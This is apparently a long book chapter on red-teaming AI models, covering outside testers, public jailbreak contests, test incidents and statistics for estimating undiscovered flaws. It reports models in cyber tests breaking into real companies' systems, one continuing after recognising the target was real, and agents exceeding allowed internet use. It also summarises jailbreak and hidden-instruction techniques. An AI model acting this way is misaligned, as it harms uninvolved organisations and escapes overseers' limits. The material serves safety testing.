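OpenAI's staff usually decide what to test first, because they have seen the early results and know what the new model should be able to do. For each subject, they try to write down what could go wrong, who might cause it and who would be harmed. They then look for testers suited to those questions. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For DALL-E 3, misinformation and bias mattered more. OpenAI also considers testers' education, age, gender, location and languages.

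The experts can add to the plan once they start, but the staff's first list affects who is invited. If nobody at OpenAI thinks of tenancy law, the company probably won't invite a housing lawyer who could point out the gap.

OpenAI can give testers four kinds of access:

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do before anything restrains it | It is harder to use and behaves differently from the product |
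| Early model with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses harmful requests | The product will have further protection |
| Unreleased system with safeguards in and around the model | Whether the filters and the model work together | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement that users will face |
| Released product | How safe the product is in normal use | The public already has it |

A chemist who tests the first version may get dangerous instructions that the finished product would block. OpenAI learns from this test how much its filters have to block, but the test doesn't show whether the filters will work.

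Testers may use the ordinary product, use a program to send prompts, or work on a page that shows several answers side by side. Some receive a list of risks to test, while others can explore freely. They usually record the conversation, the type of harm, how serious it is and why they think so.

In tests of GPT-4o's voice feature, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Testers of DALL-E got past its defences against sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of one thing that produce a picture resembling another. OpenAI strengthened those defences before launch.

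### Turning findings into repeatable tests

Experts are expensive, and the model keeps changing after they leave, so OpenAI turns some of their findings into automated tests. Staff first check whether the behaviour an expert found breaks an existing rule. If no rule covers it, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave.

For DALL-E 3, the outside testers' prompts exposed gaps in areas such as misinformation and images of self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more similar prompts. Users' requests reached DALL-E 3 through a language model, which could refuse or reword them. A grader based on GPT-4 checked that the language model refused or reworded every prompt that broke the rules. OpenAI could easily repeat this test on every new version.

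Some findings lead to a new subject of study rather than a set of prompts. After testers discovered that GPT-4 could read and write encoded text such as base64, OpenAI built tests of whether the model could encode a message for another model to decode.

Ahmad and colleagues admit several limits to this kind of testing. Its findings go out of date as the product changes, and smaller organisations may not be able to afford it. Disturbing material can harm the testers, and a newly discovered jailbreak can help attackers if it leaks. Testers who do their own research or run their own businesses may gain an unfair advantage from seeing the model early. As models improve, fewer people will know enough to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

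Outside testers may also disagree with OpenAI about what counts as a failure. OpenAI decides that, and also whether to launch. Ahmad and colleagues think red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold companies accountable for the risks testers find, but they don't propose either in detail.

### Government institutes as testers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers. Its staff include people who attack AI systems for a living, and it doesn't sell a competing product.

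AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra shows why a second tester is useful. The model got a perfect score in OpenAI's own test of staying within limits, but in AISI's simulations it attacked a software supplier without permission more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Developers still have some control over what an institute can test. In August, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. For cybersecurity tests, AISI has used OpenAI models without the classifiers (programs that flag dangerous requests) to find out what the models can do when nothing blocks them. Contestants on public websites usually can't get that kind of access.

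### Anthropic's two classifier challenges

Anthropic has tested one safety system with both invited attackers and the public. The system was designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer almost every dangerous question in a subject. One classifier checks what the user sends to Claude, and another checks what Claude writes. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples of harmful and harmless text, generated from a "constitution" that lists what the system should allow and block.

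*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the invited test, which Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, and an Anthropic blog post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives its results.

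| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Answered all the questions | No report | Four entrants |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

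Anthropic usually puts the bounty's hours at "over 3,000" because the total is uncertain, plausibly between 3,242 and 7,417. The headcounts for the bounty and the public challenge aren't quite comparable. Bounty participants counted as active if they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. All 339 people counted in the public challenge passed the first question, so that figure may leave out people who tried and failed.

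#### What the invited testers found

The bounty testers submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as such a model would give, no report contained answers to more than five questions. The best tester reached six by combining reports.

Many of the better attacks exploited the grading more than the classifiers. A grader awarded points for each relevant fact in an answer, so some testers got Claude to write at great length, hoping to score more points. Others reworded a question about a poison until it sounded like one about ordinary food chemistry. Sharma and colleagues think these answers were often much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

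One report first looked like a universal jailbreak but turned out to depend on a mistake in the surrounding software. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the mistake, which meant the system could send the tester up to 128 more tokens (small pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the main goal was a single universal jailbreak. He thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps.

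Sharma and colleagues defend this by arguing that someone without training would need reliable help at every stage of making a weapon. If a process has ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. It also fits a beginner better than a trained chemist, who may need help with only one step and so could succeed with a partial jailbreak.

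#### Why the public succeeded

The two groups probably attacked different systems, so the results don't establish that the public beat the experts. The bounty used a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it safer but useless as a product.

Anthropic then built an updated version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. The company doesn't say outright that the public challenge used this version, but the timing suggests it did, as does the fact that the challenge and the updated version's tests both focused on chemical weapons. If so, the public faced classifiers that let far more text through than the earlier version did.

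Feedback also came much sooner in the public contest, where contestants could use an automatic grader to check whether an attack was working. Most bounty testers had one chance to resubmit a report after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would get no such feedback and might have to try the model's instructions to find out whether they were right.

The difference could also be luck. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random, on average once every 3,700 hours, testers of the same system would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time (e^−1.28 ≈ 0.28). To compare the groups properly, Anthropic would have to have each group test both versions, with the same questions, grader and prizes.

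The public challenge is good evidence that the system it used could be broken, and it shows how easily a short test can mislead. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, so a five-day challenge would have ended without a successful contestant. Anthropic also didn't announce prize money until the third day, which may have brought in stronger competitors late. A team of two won the $20,000 prize for the first universal jailbreak. Successful contestants used codes, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words.

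Anthropic has since built a cheaper successor. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,700 hours of red-teaming in which no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. The public challenge involved more than twice that effort and produced its first complete success after five days. AISI, its American counterpart and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system.

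### DEF CON

Before Anthropic's challenge, the best-known public test was the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON 2023 in Las Vegas. Nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, supplied models. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes contestants attacking the models without knowing which company made each one.

According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with the models over two and a half days. That is about 73 messages per person, or roughly 37 prompts excluding the models' replies. The participants included 220 community college students and others from groups that rarely take part in early testing, according to the organisers' press release.

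Contestants chose from 21 tasks. Several resembled the attacks Salesforce suggested to its staff, such as getting a model to do something in another language that it refused to do in English. Judges accepted 2,702 of the 6,384 entries as successful. The three winners each received a graphics card worth $4,500.

Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop, "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale." A big enough company can, as Google had just shown when 80,000 of its employees helped test Bard that spring. Sellitto also argued, more persuasively, that companies need people with different backgrounds who will approach a model from different angles. Employees of one technology company may have a lot in common.

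At DEF CON, Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student who grew up speaking German, found that the models were more likely to state false information confidently in German than in English. Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts and culture organisation in Oklahoma, asked about a politician from the state's early history. One model praised the man's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his role in passing racist laws. A tester who didn't know the history could have accepted the answer.

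Coverage was uneven despite the large number of participants. The most popular task, extracting a hidden credit card number, attracted 2,350 conversations, while only 191 dealt with whether a model treated similar questions about majority and minority groups inconsistently. A company that wants to know about such inconsistency may learn more from a few people asked to study it than from thousands who can choose more entertaining tasks.

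Judging was difficult as well. One contestant, whose task was to make a model rank some groups of people as less valuable than others, got it to say that doctors were more valuable than people in other jobs. The judges couldn't agree on whether this counted.

The 2024 contest was closer to formal testing. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) contrasts it with the 2023 contest, in which competitors looked for individual prompts that worked on many models. In 2024, competitors studied a single model, OLMo, and tried to show that its model card, a document describing what the model can do and where it fails, was wrong or incomplete.

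The winner of the main prize, a researcher at CSET, asked OLMo to summarise laws that don't exist, and it readily invented their contents. After the judges asked for more evidence, he submitted 20 prompts with the success rate of each. The developers then added a warning to the model card that OLMo might give professional advice and could not replace a qualified person.

### The Gray Swan Arena

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs a permanent website called the Arena where anyone can compete for money by breaking AI models. Developers can therefore get public testing without organising their own event.

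From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and AISI ran a contest in which people attacked AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, some of them not yet released. The agents worked in 44 fictional settings with simulated tools, so a successful attack might make an agent show a stranger the records of a made-up patient. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and the prizes totalled $171,800.

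More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4% of the total. The published attack success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because the organisers divided successes by sessions rather than attempts. Contestants eventually got every model to show every type of forbidden behaviour.

Where the attacker put the hostile text made a large difference:

| Forbidden behaviour | Typed to the agent | Hidden in material the agent read |
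|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |

For the shop with the returns chatbot, this suggests that testers should spend at least as much time on the "reason for return" box as on the chat, because a customer may be more likely to fool the chatbot with a fake manager's note there than by arguing with it.

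Attacks that worked on one model also easily worked on others, especially if they had beaten the most resistant models. Some worked in many settings after contestants changed only the harmful request. The organisers kept 4,700 of the best attacks as a benchmark and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Most models broke nearly all the rules within ten attempts, and more capable models weren't reliably safer. All of these models are now old, so their failure rates can't be applied to current agents.

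Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The contest covers only hidden instructions, the kind of attack that worked best in 2025. New scenarios appear every week until 2 November.

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people can now do this work. When the Arena opened in September 2024, its targets were chatbots, and skilled contestants could usually break even the best-defended within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the contestant may have to create a web page or forum post for the agent to find. Fredrikson told Kahn that about 15,000 people still belong to the Arena's online community,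 but only because the company has worked to keep them interested. The new site includes lessons for beginners.

Only a small share of the people who sign up for a public contest may be skilled enough to test a well-protected product. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes another contest, a ten-day event that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box held in September 2025. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took part. About 98% of those participants solved the first task, but only about 34%, or around 74 people, solved the last, which had several layers of defence.

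### Secrecy, time and money

Prize money can be low for the amount of testing it buys, but it is only part of the cost. Anthropic's bounty cost about $20 per hour of testing and its public challenge about $15, based on the company's own estimates of the hours. Gray Swan's 2025 prizes came to less than $3 per successful attack. These are averages, and most contestants presumably earned little or nothing. The figures also exclude the cost of building the website, judging the entries and reviewing the results. Employees have to spend time explaining what they want and checking what comes back, as they do with Salesforce's outside vendors.

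Companies that work with outsiders must also decide what to tell them and what they may repeat. Anthropic told its bounty testers how the classifiers were arranged, which helped them attack the system but would also help a criminal. Gray Swan runs private arenas where vetted testers sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards, while the public gets only models with safeguards.

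Confidentiality can protect a company's reputation as well as the public. AI companies joined the 2023 DEF CON contest only under pressure from the White House. Sven Cattell, who founded the group that hosted it, told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like". The organisers did not expect to be able to publish a comparison of the companies' models, which a customer choosing between them would most want to see.

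Outsiders often have little time. At DEF CON they had 50 minutes. Irregular, a specialist Israeli firm that tests unreleased models for several large developers, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it usually has to return results within about 48 to 72 hours. In that time it runs thousands of simulations on at least two models, the new one and an older one for comparison. The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes other Irregular tests that last days or weeks. The Wall Street Journal's reporters had three weeks with Claudius and needed about two of them to break the improved version.

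A paid tester also depends on the company whose product it tests. A firm that embarrasses a developer may lose the contract, and few other companies develop the most advanced models. Public contests have a milder form of the same problem, since the companies that sponsor the Arena also supply many of its targets. Irregular's conduct after a serious failure in 2026 shows how a contractor's duties to its customers can delay public disclosure, though none of this shows that a tester has hidden a result.

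### Tests that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had entered real computer systems during tests run with Irregular. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers switch off some of the usual safeguards to see what the model itself can do, so they rely on the test environment to contain it.

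Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

| Model | What it did | Its response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered the systems of a company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of data | Recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued |
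| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Considered the possibility, but decided it was still in a simulation |
| An internal test model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

To publish the package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which at first seemed to require a phone number. It tried to get money to pay for a number before it found a free email provider that didn't require one. Anthropic thinks the lengths it went to were a fault in the model's behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings. But the company blames the incidents mainly on the test environment, and says the safeguards in its released products would have blocked the attacks.

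Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review 141,006 old test runs. Six of those runs had reached real organisations. Someone reading 1,000 of the records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular adds that the problem usually appeared hundreds of turns into a run, and that ordinary security alarms are of limited use because the model is supposed to be attacking something. Checking that the machines had no route to the internet would have been much easier. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

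At OpenAI, a model also attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then used credentials it had found to operate the site. Meta learned of its case from Irregular. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Google was the last to confirm a case, saying on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May.

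Irregular says all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which it traces to a single test scenario. One contractor making one mistake would be less alarming than four developers separately losing control of their models. But the claim doesn't fit Anthropic's account very well. Anthropic describes three fictional scenarios, and only the first involved a company name that matched a real one. All three had open internet access, so "one issue" is reasonable only if it refers to that access.

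Irregular published its own findings after its customers had made their statements, and says it waited out of respect for their processes. It had earlier declined to tell a reporter whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Even the later report gave no total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic continue to work with the firm.

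AISI had a containment failure of its own in July 2026. It had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents had clear instructions about which simulated networks they could attack, but not about how they could use the rest of the internet. AISI found 19 events in which they went too far. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of them. It used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, opened accounts with outside services, and put attack code on a publicly accessible server. OpenAI says there is no evidence that the code affected anyone. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

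Keeping the work in-house doesn't eliminate this risk. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in OpenAI's own test environment. But using an outside firm adds the risk that each organisation will assume the other has secured the connection, which is roughly what happened between Anthropic and Irregular. They could have prevented this by agreeing in writing on which systems were in scope and having someone test the connection before each run.

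Gray Swan now tries to break out of its own simulated environments before contestants use them, and hires others to try as well. Its rules require a person to direct each agent in a contest. It bans anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it shouldn't.

Irregular has cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a better way to contain them, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. That should prevent a repeat, but the firm argues that some tests need the internet to be realistic, because real attackers use it. A model that looks harmless offline may be more dangerous once it can search for tools and passwords online.

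## What staff, bots and outsiders each find and miss

Outside testing carries risks, as the Irregular incidents showed, but a company that tests only with its own staff will miss some problems. The table compares eight documented cases.

| Testers | Knowledge of the product | Variety of users | Scale | Independence | Cost | Power to force a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce contest staff | Mixed | Volunteers, mostly reached through AI and security channels | Over 100 people | Low, but anonymity allowed | Staff time and seven prizes | None reported |
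| Google staff trying Bard | Mixed | Nearly half of one company | 80,000 people | Low | Perhaps 160,000 hours or more | None; senior leaders decided |
| Microsoft's AI Red Team | High | Specialists, with outside help | Over 100 operations in 2025 | Separate from product groups, but same employer | Permanent salaries; budget unpublished | None; product teams make the fixes |
| Clinicians and others testing ChatGPT | High in medicine | Clinicians, students and technical staff | 80 people, 376 prompts | High | Experts' time, including six reviewers | None |
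| Persona bots | Whatever their instructions contain | As wide as the personas, but bots behave alike | Thousands of conversations | Depends on who writes the goals and checks the grading | Low per conversation, plus human review | None |
| Journalists testing Claudius | Low at first | One newsroom | Nearly 70 people | High | Stock given away | Publicity only |
| Anthropic's invited bounty hunters | Told how the classifiers were arranged | Experienced attackers | 183 people | Moderate; Anthropic set the questions | $95,000 in payments | None |
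| Gray Swan's public contestants | Low | Anyone, but mostly keen attackers | Almost 2,000 people | Moderate; developers sponsored it | $171,800 in prizes, plus running costs | None |

As far as the published accounts show, none of these groups could stop a launch or order a fix.

The testers who know a product best usually work for the company that makes it. Their knowledge helps when a failure involves several parts of a system, as when Microsoft's team found an outdated program behind a video application. But it can also narrow their search. One red-teamer told Ren and colleagues that people who know how a model was trained look for bugs along the same lines, so they run into defences the developers have already prepared. Another said his manager had told testers to skip attacks documented online because the engineers would already have fixed them. That assumption is risky because old failures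 can return when a developer changes the model.

Employees may also lack knowledge outside software. Majumdar and colleagues cite research suggesting that most employees who red-team know little about linguistics, history, law or ethics.

A large group of testers can still lack variety. Google's testers far outnumbered everyone else in the table, but they all worked for one technology company and presumably included no children. Public contests draw on a wider population, but the contestants choose what to attack. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six early exercises and found that crowds with little time concentrated on harms that were easy to produce. Some testers kept returning to the same type of harm. Invited experts usually had fewer limits on their time and explored risks in more detail.

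Asking the same people to play different roles widens the search for failures without adding testers. The Royal Society describes a two-hour exercise in which participants tried to get disinformation from Llama 2, a language model made by Meta. They were more effective when they played profiteers, attention-seekers or organised propagandists than when they played well-meaning people. This fits the finding that "expert" personas make automated attacks more successful. Well-meaning users may still run into failures that nobody in the exercise was trying to cause.

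The cost of each distinct flaw is more informative than the cost of each conversation, which makes bots look cheapest because their conversations cost so little. Suppose the shop with the returns chatbot tests it with bots, spending £300 on computing and £2,700 on staff to read the results. If this finds six distinct flaws, they cost £500 each. A two-day contest for 20 employees, at £250 per person per day, costs £10,000. If it finds 25 distinct flaws, they cost £400 each. The comparison could easily go the other way, and it ignores how serious the flaws are.

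All the testers in the table also stand in for people who use the tool, so they can easily miss harm to people who are affected by it without using it. For example, the returns chatbot gave Carol's address to her father, and she couldn't object because she wasn't in the conversation.

### Measuring coverage

The easiest way to measure a test's coverage is to count the categories of failure it has examined. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an automated tester by how many of six threat categories it triggers. A tester that found one flaw in each category would have full coverage by this measure, even if it had missed hundreds of others. The paper therefore also reports how many distinct, confirmed flaws the tester finds per unit of time, how serious they are and how different they are from known attacks.

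Harm categories can also leave out the circumstances in which people use a tool. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or use collections of attack prompts. They concluded that the practitioners' ideas of risk lead them to overlook the setting, the type of interaction and the particular user. For example, a shop could test for every harm on its list without checking how its AI tool handles a confused pensioner returning someone else's kettle.

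Nobody can list every possible failure, so testers can't measure exactly what share of failures a test covers. Statistics can help estimate how often the tool might still fail in ordinary use and how many flaws the testers have yet to find.

### What 3,000 clean conversations show

Suppose people read 3,000 randomly chosen customer conversations from the shop and find no failures. As with PatientGPT's 400 conversations, this only puts an upper limit on the true failure rate. The rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, since a sample this size would then show no failures about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05).

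This is an example of the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. The limit is the failure rate *p* at which *n* trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

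If customers have a million conversations with the chatbot, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 1,000 failures. There may be far fewer, or none, but the test can't rule out 1,000. To lower that limit to ten failures in a million, the shop would need about 300,000 test conversations without a failure.

The total also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries in the same way, but tries three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, a wider one adds failures to refuse, and the widest adds gibberish. The shop would have to decide, for example, whether wrongly promising a refund counts if it never pays the money.

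Tests that find no failures are also a poor way to compare two versions of a tool. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), researchers typically saw no failures in 2,000 runs of each model. They could say that failures were rare, but not whether further training had made them rarer. By the rule of three, both models could have failed up to about 0.15% of the time, and one could have failed 100 times as often as the other.

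They deliberately made the failure more common by partly reversing the effect of the further training on the model's raw output scores. They then measured the failure where it occurred often enough to count, and used the result to estimate the rate in the original model. A company that rents its model may not have enough control over it to do this.

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the shop's 3,000 conversations consist of 100 customer requests repeated 30 times each. If the chatbot either always succeeds or always fails on a given request, the shop has effectively tested only 100 cases, and the upper limit is about 3%. Repeating requests is still useful, because many failures happen only some of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failure estimates that were near zero after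 a few tries of each prompt and settled at a higher level only after more tries.

Neither approach can find the rarest failures. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of an unsafe answer that appears once in a million tries, which ten tries per prompt would almost certainly miss. Graders, whether people or models, can also mark an unsafe conversation as clean, which makes rare failures even harder to find.

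### Why attack prompts aren't a random sample

The rule of three applies to ordinary use only if the test conversations resemble it. Red-teamers choose prompts they expect to break the tool, so an attack success rate of 12% doesn't imply 120,000 wrongful refunds in a million ordinary conversations.

A test in which every attack fails can mislead too. Suppose 3,000 attempts to get a gift card from a shop's chatbot all fail, but they all use a version of the expired-card story. The shop has good evidence that this story no longer works, but it has learned little about whether forged receipts would, and almost nothing about whether the chatbot gives away other customers' addresses.

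A proper sample is hard to get before launch because no real customers are using the chatbot yet. The shop could use old conversations between customers and its human staff, but people may write differently to a chatbot. It could also release the chatbot to a few customers first, as Hartford HealthCare did with PatientGPT. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that data from such a trial can't account for changes in use over time. If someone posts a trick for free gift cards on a forum in December, conversations from October won't include it.

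Jones and colleagues also tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimated the probability that each query would produce a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. A query that produces a harmless answer in the test might still have a 1% chance of producing a dangerous one, and a few such queries often account for much of the risk.

With 1,000 test queries, the researchers could see roughly how dangerous the worst 1 in 1,000 was. To estimate the worst 1 in 100,000, they gave each query a score, −log(−log *p*), where *p* is its probability of producing the bad answer. At high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a threshold falls roughly linearly as the threshold rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

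Researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000. For misuse, such as requests for help with dangerous chemicals, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is impressive for such a small test, but the true risk behind a forecast of 1% could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. When the researchers forecast the danger from the single worst query, their estimate was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

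The tested models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. It helps with the difference in scale between 1,000 test queries and a million real ones, but it doesn't correct for red-teamers behaving differently from customers.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

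A company can use a method called capture-recapture, with two independent groups of testers, to estimate how many flaws an AI tool has. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and then catch a second batch. If few of the second batch have marks, the lake probably holds many more fish.

Suppose the shop's staff find 40 flaws in the returns chatbot and outsiders find 30, of which 12 are flaws that the staff also found. The outsiders therefore found 12 of the staff's 40 flaws, or 30%. If they found 30% of all the flaws, their own 30 imply a total of 100:

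estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the groups found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain unseen. The estimated coverage is 58%.

The estimate is rough even if the method's assumptions hold. If there really were 100 flaws, equally easy to find, chance alone could easily produce an overlap from 8 to 16. An overlap of 8 would give an estimate of 150 flaws, and an overlap of 16 an estimate of 75.

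A bigger problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Both groups tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. This example would produce the same results as before, on average, with twice as many flaws:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Found by staff | 24 (60%) | 16 (10%) | 40 |
| Found by outsiders | 18 (45%) | 12 (7.5%) | 30 |
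| Expected overlap | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

The shop would still estimate that 42 flaws remained, but the real number would be 142.

Shared blind spots affect the estimate even more. If nobody in either group speaks Welsh, flaws that appear only in Welsh can't affect the overlap, so the estimate leaves them out, however many there are.

The estimate can also be too high. If staff look only at the refund software and outsiders look only at what the chatbot says, they may find few of the same flaws, which raises the estimate. The two groups therefore need the same version of the product and the same broad instructions, and they must not share their findings until both have finished. Someone also has to decide which reports describe the same flaw. If that person counts two reports of one flaw as separate flaws, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total rises.

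Researchers have used similar methods on software and language models. *STADS* (2018) treats software flaws as undiscovered species and measures coverage as the number found divided by the estimated total. *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) applies capture-recapture to samples of text to measure how well language models write, rather than how many flaws they have.

*STADS* also discusses how likely the next test is to reveal something new, which can help a company decide when to stop. A common estimate divides the number of flaws that have appeared exactly once by the number of tests. If 15 flaws have each appeared once in 3,000 bot conversations, the chance is about 0.5%, or one new flaw every 200 conversations, and the shop might reasonably keep testing. If only one flaw has appeared once, the bots have probably found most of what they can, and the shop would do better to change the personas or bring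 in human testers.

### Meta's Llama 2 exercise

Another way to judge progress is to measure how long testers take to find each problem. Meta did this while developing Llama 2, a family of models it released for anyone to download in July 2023. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that over 350 people took part in the red-teaming, including employees, contract workers and people from outside vendors. Meta doesn't say how many came from each group, so the results don't show whether staff or outsiders did better.

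The testers included specialists in election fraud, cybersecurity, law, civil rights and creative writing. Meta gave them definitions of the risks and a few examples, then put them in small teams that each focused on one type of harm or attack. After each conversation, the tester recorded the kind of risk and rated its severity on a five-point scale. Meta was testing only the model's English answers, but testers could write in other languages to try to get around its defences.

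Meta's red-teamers found that requests for a song or poem could often get the model to produce content it refused to provide when asked directly. Hiding a harmful request in positive, "empowering" language also worked. Meta used the results to train the next version of the model, then repeated the exercise several times over the following months.

To track progress, Meta counted how many prompts per person per hour produced a rule-breaking answer. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), the rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45. A tester found such a prompt about every 33 minutes at first, and about every two hours and 13 minutes by the end. Meta doesn't give the figures for its larger models.

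Time per success has an advantage over an attack success rate because it reflects how much work an attacker has to do. Microsoft's red team argues that companies should make attacks take more effort than they are worth, and this measure is a direct way to check. But like Salesforce's leaderboard, it counts prompts rather than distinct flaws.

The fall could also have causes other than a safer model, because the rate is attempts per hour multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose a tester starts by making 18 attempts an hour and 10% succeed, which gives 1.8 successes an hour. Months later, the tester is bored and makes only nine attempts an hour, of which 5% succeed, which gives 0.45. The rate has fallen by three-quarters, but the model's chance of failing on each attempt has only halved.

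Testers may also run out of ideas, which would lower the share of attempts that succeed. Anthropic's employees eventually grew tired of tricking Claudius, and journalists soon found that the agent could still be fooled. Meta's later rounds may have involved different people, harder categories or longer conversations. Meta doesn't say whether the same testers took part throughout or how many hours they worked. The bias could also run the other way, since testers who improve with practice would make a safer model look less safe than it is.

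Meta had a second measure that didn't depend on testers' energy. It tested each new version with prompts that had succeeded in earlier rounds, and on average 90% of them failed. But Meta had used data from these exercises to train the models, so the figure may exaggerate the improvement, as reusing Salesforce's contest prompts would.

Fresh testers could distinguish between these explanations. Meta could have recruited 40 people who had never attacked the model and had each spend an hour on the old version and an hour on the new one, in random order, without telling them which was which. If they had found 1.8 problems an hour in the old version and 0.45 in the new one, tiredness could not have caused the drop.

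*Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary on the release, reports that people outside Meta quickly found several more problems in early public testing. Meta could neither withdraw the model nor fully repair it because people had already downloaded it. At the Royal Society exercise, participants submitted over 260 responses in two hours, most of which contained apparent misinformation. The model's safeguards generally worked against well-known false claims about COVID-19 and climate change, which would make sense if Meta had prepared mainly for the falsehoods it knew about.

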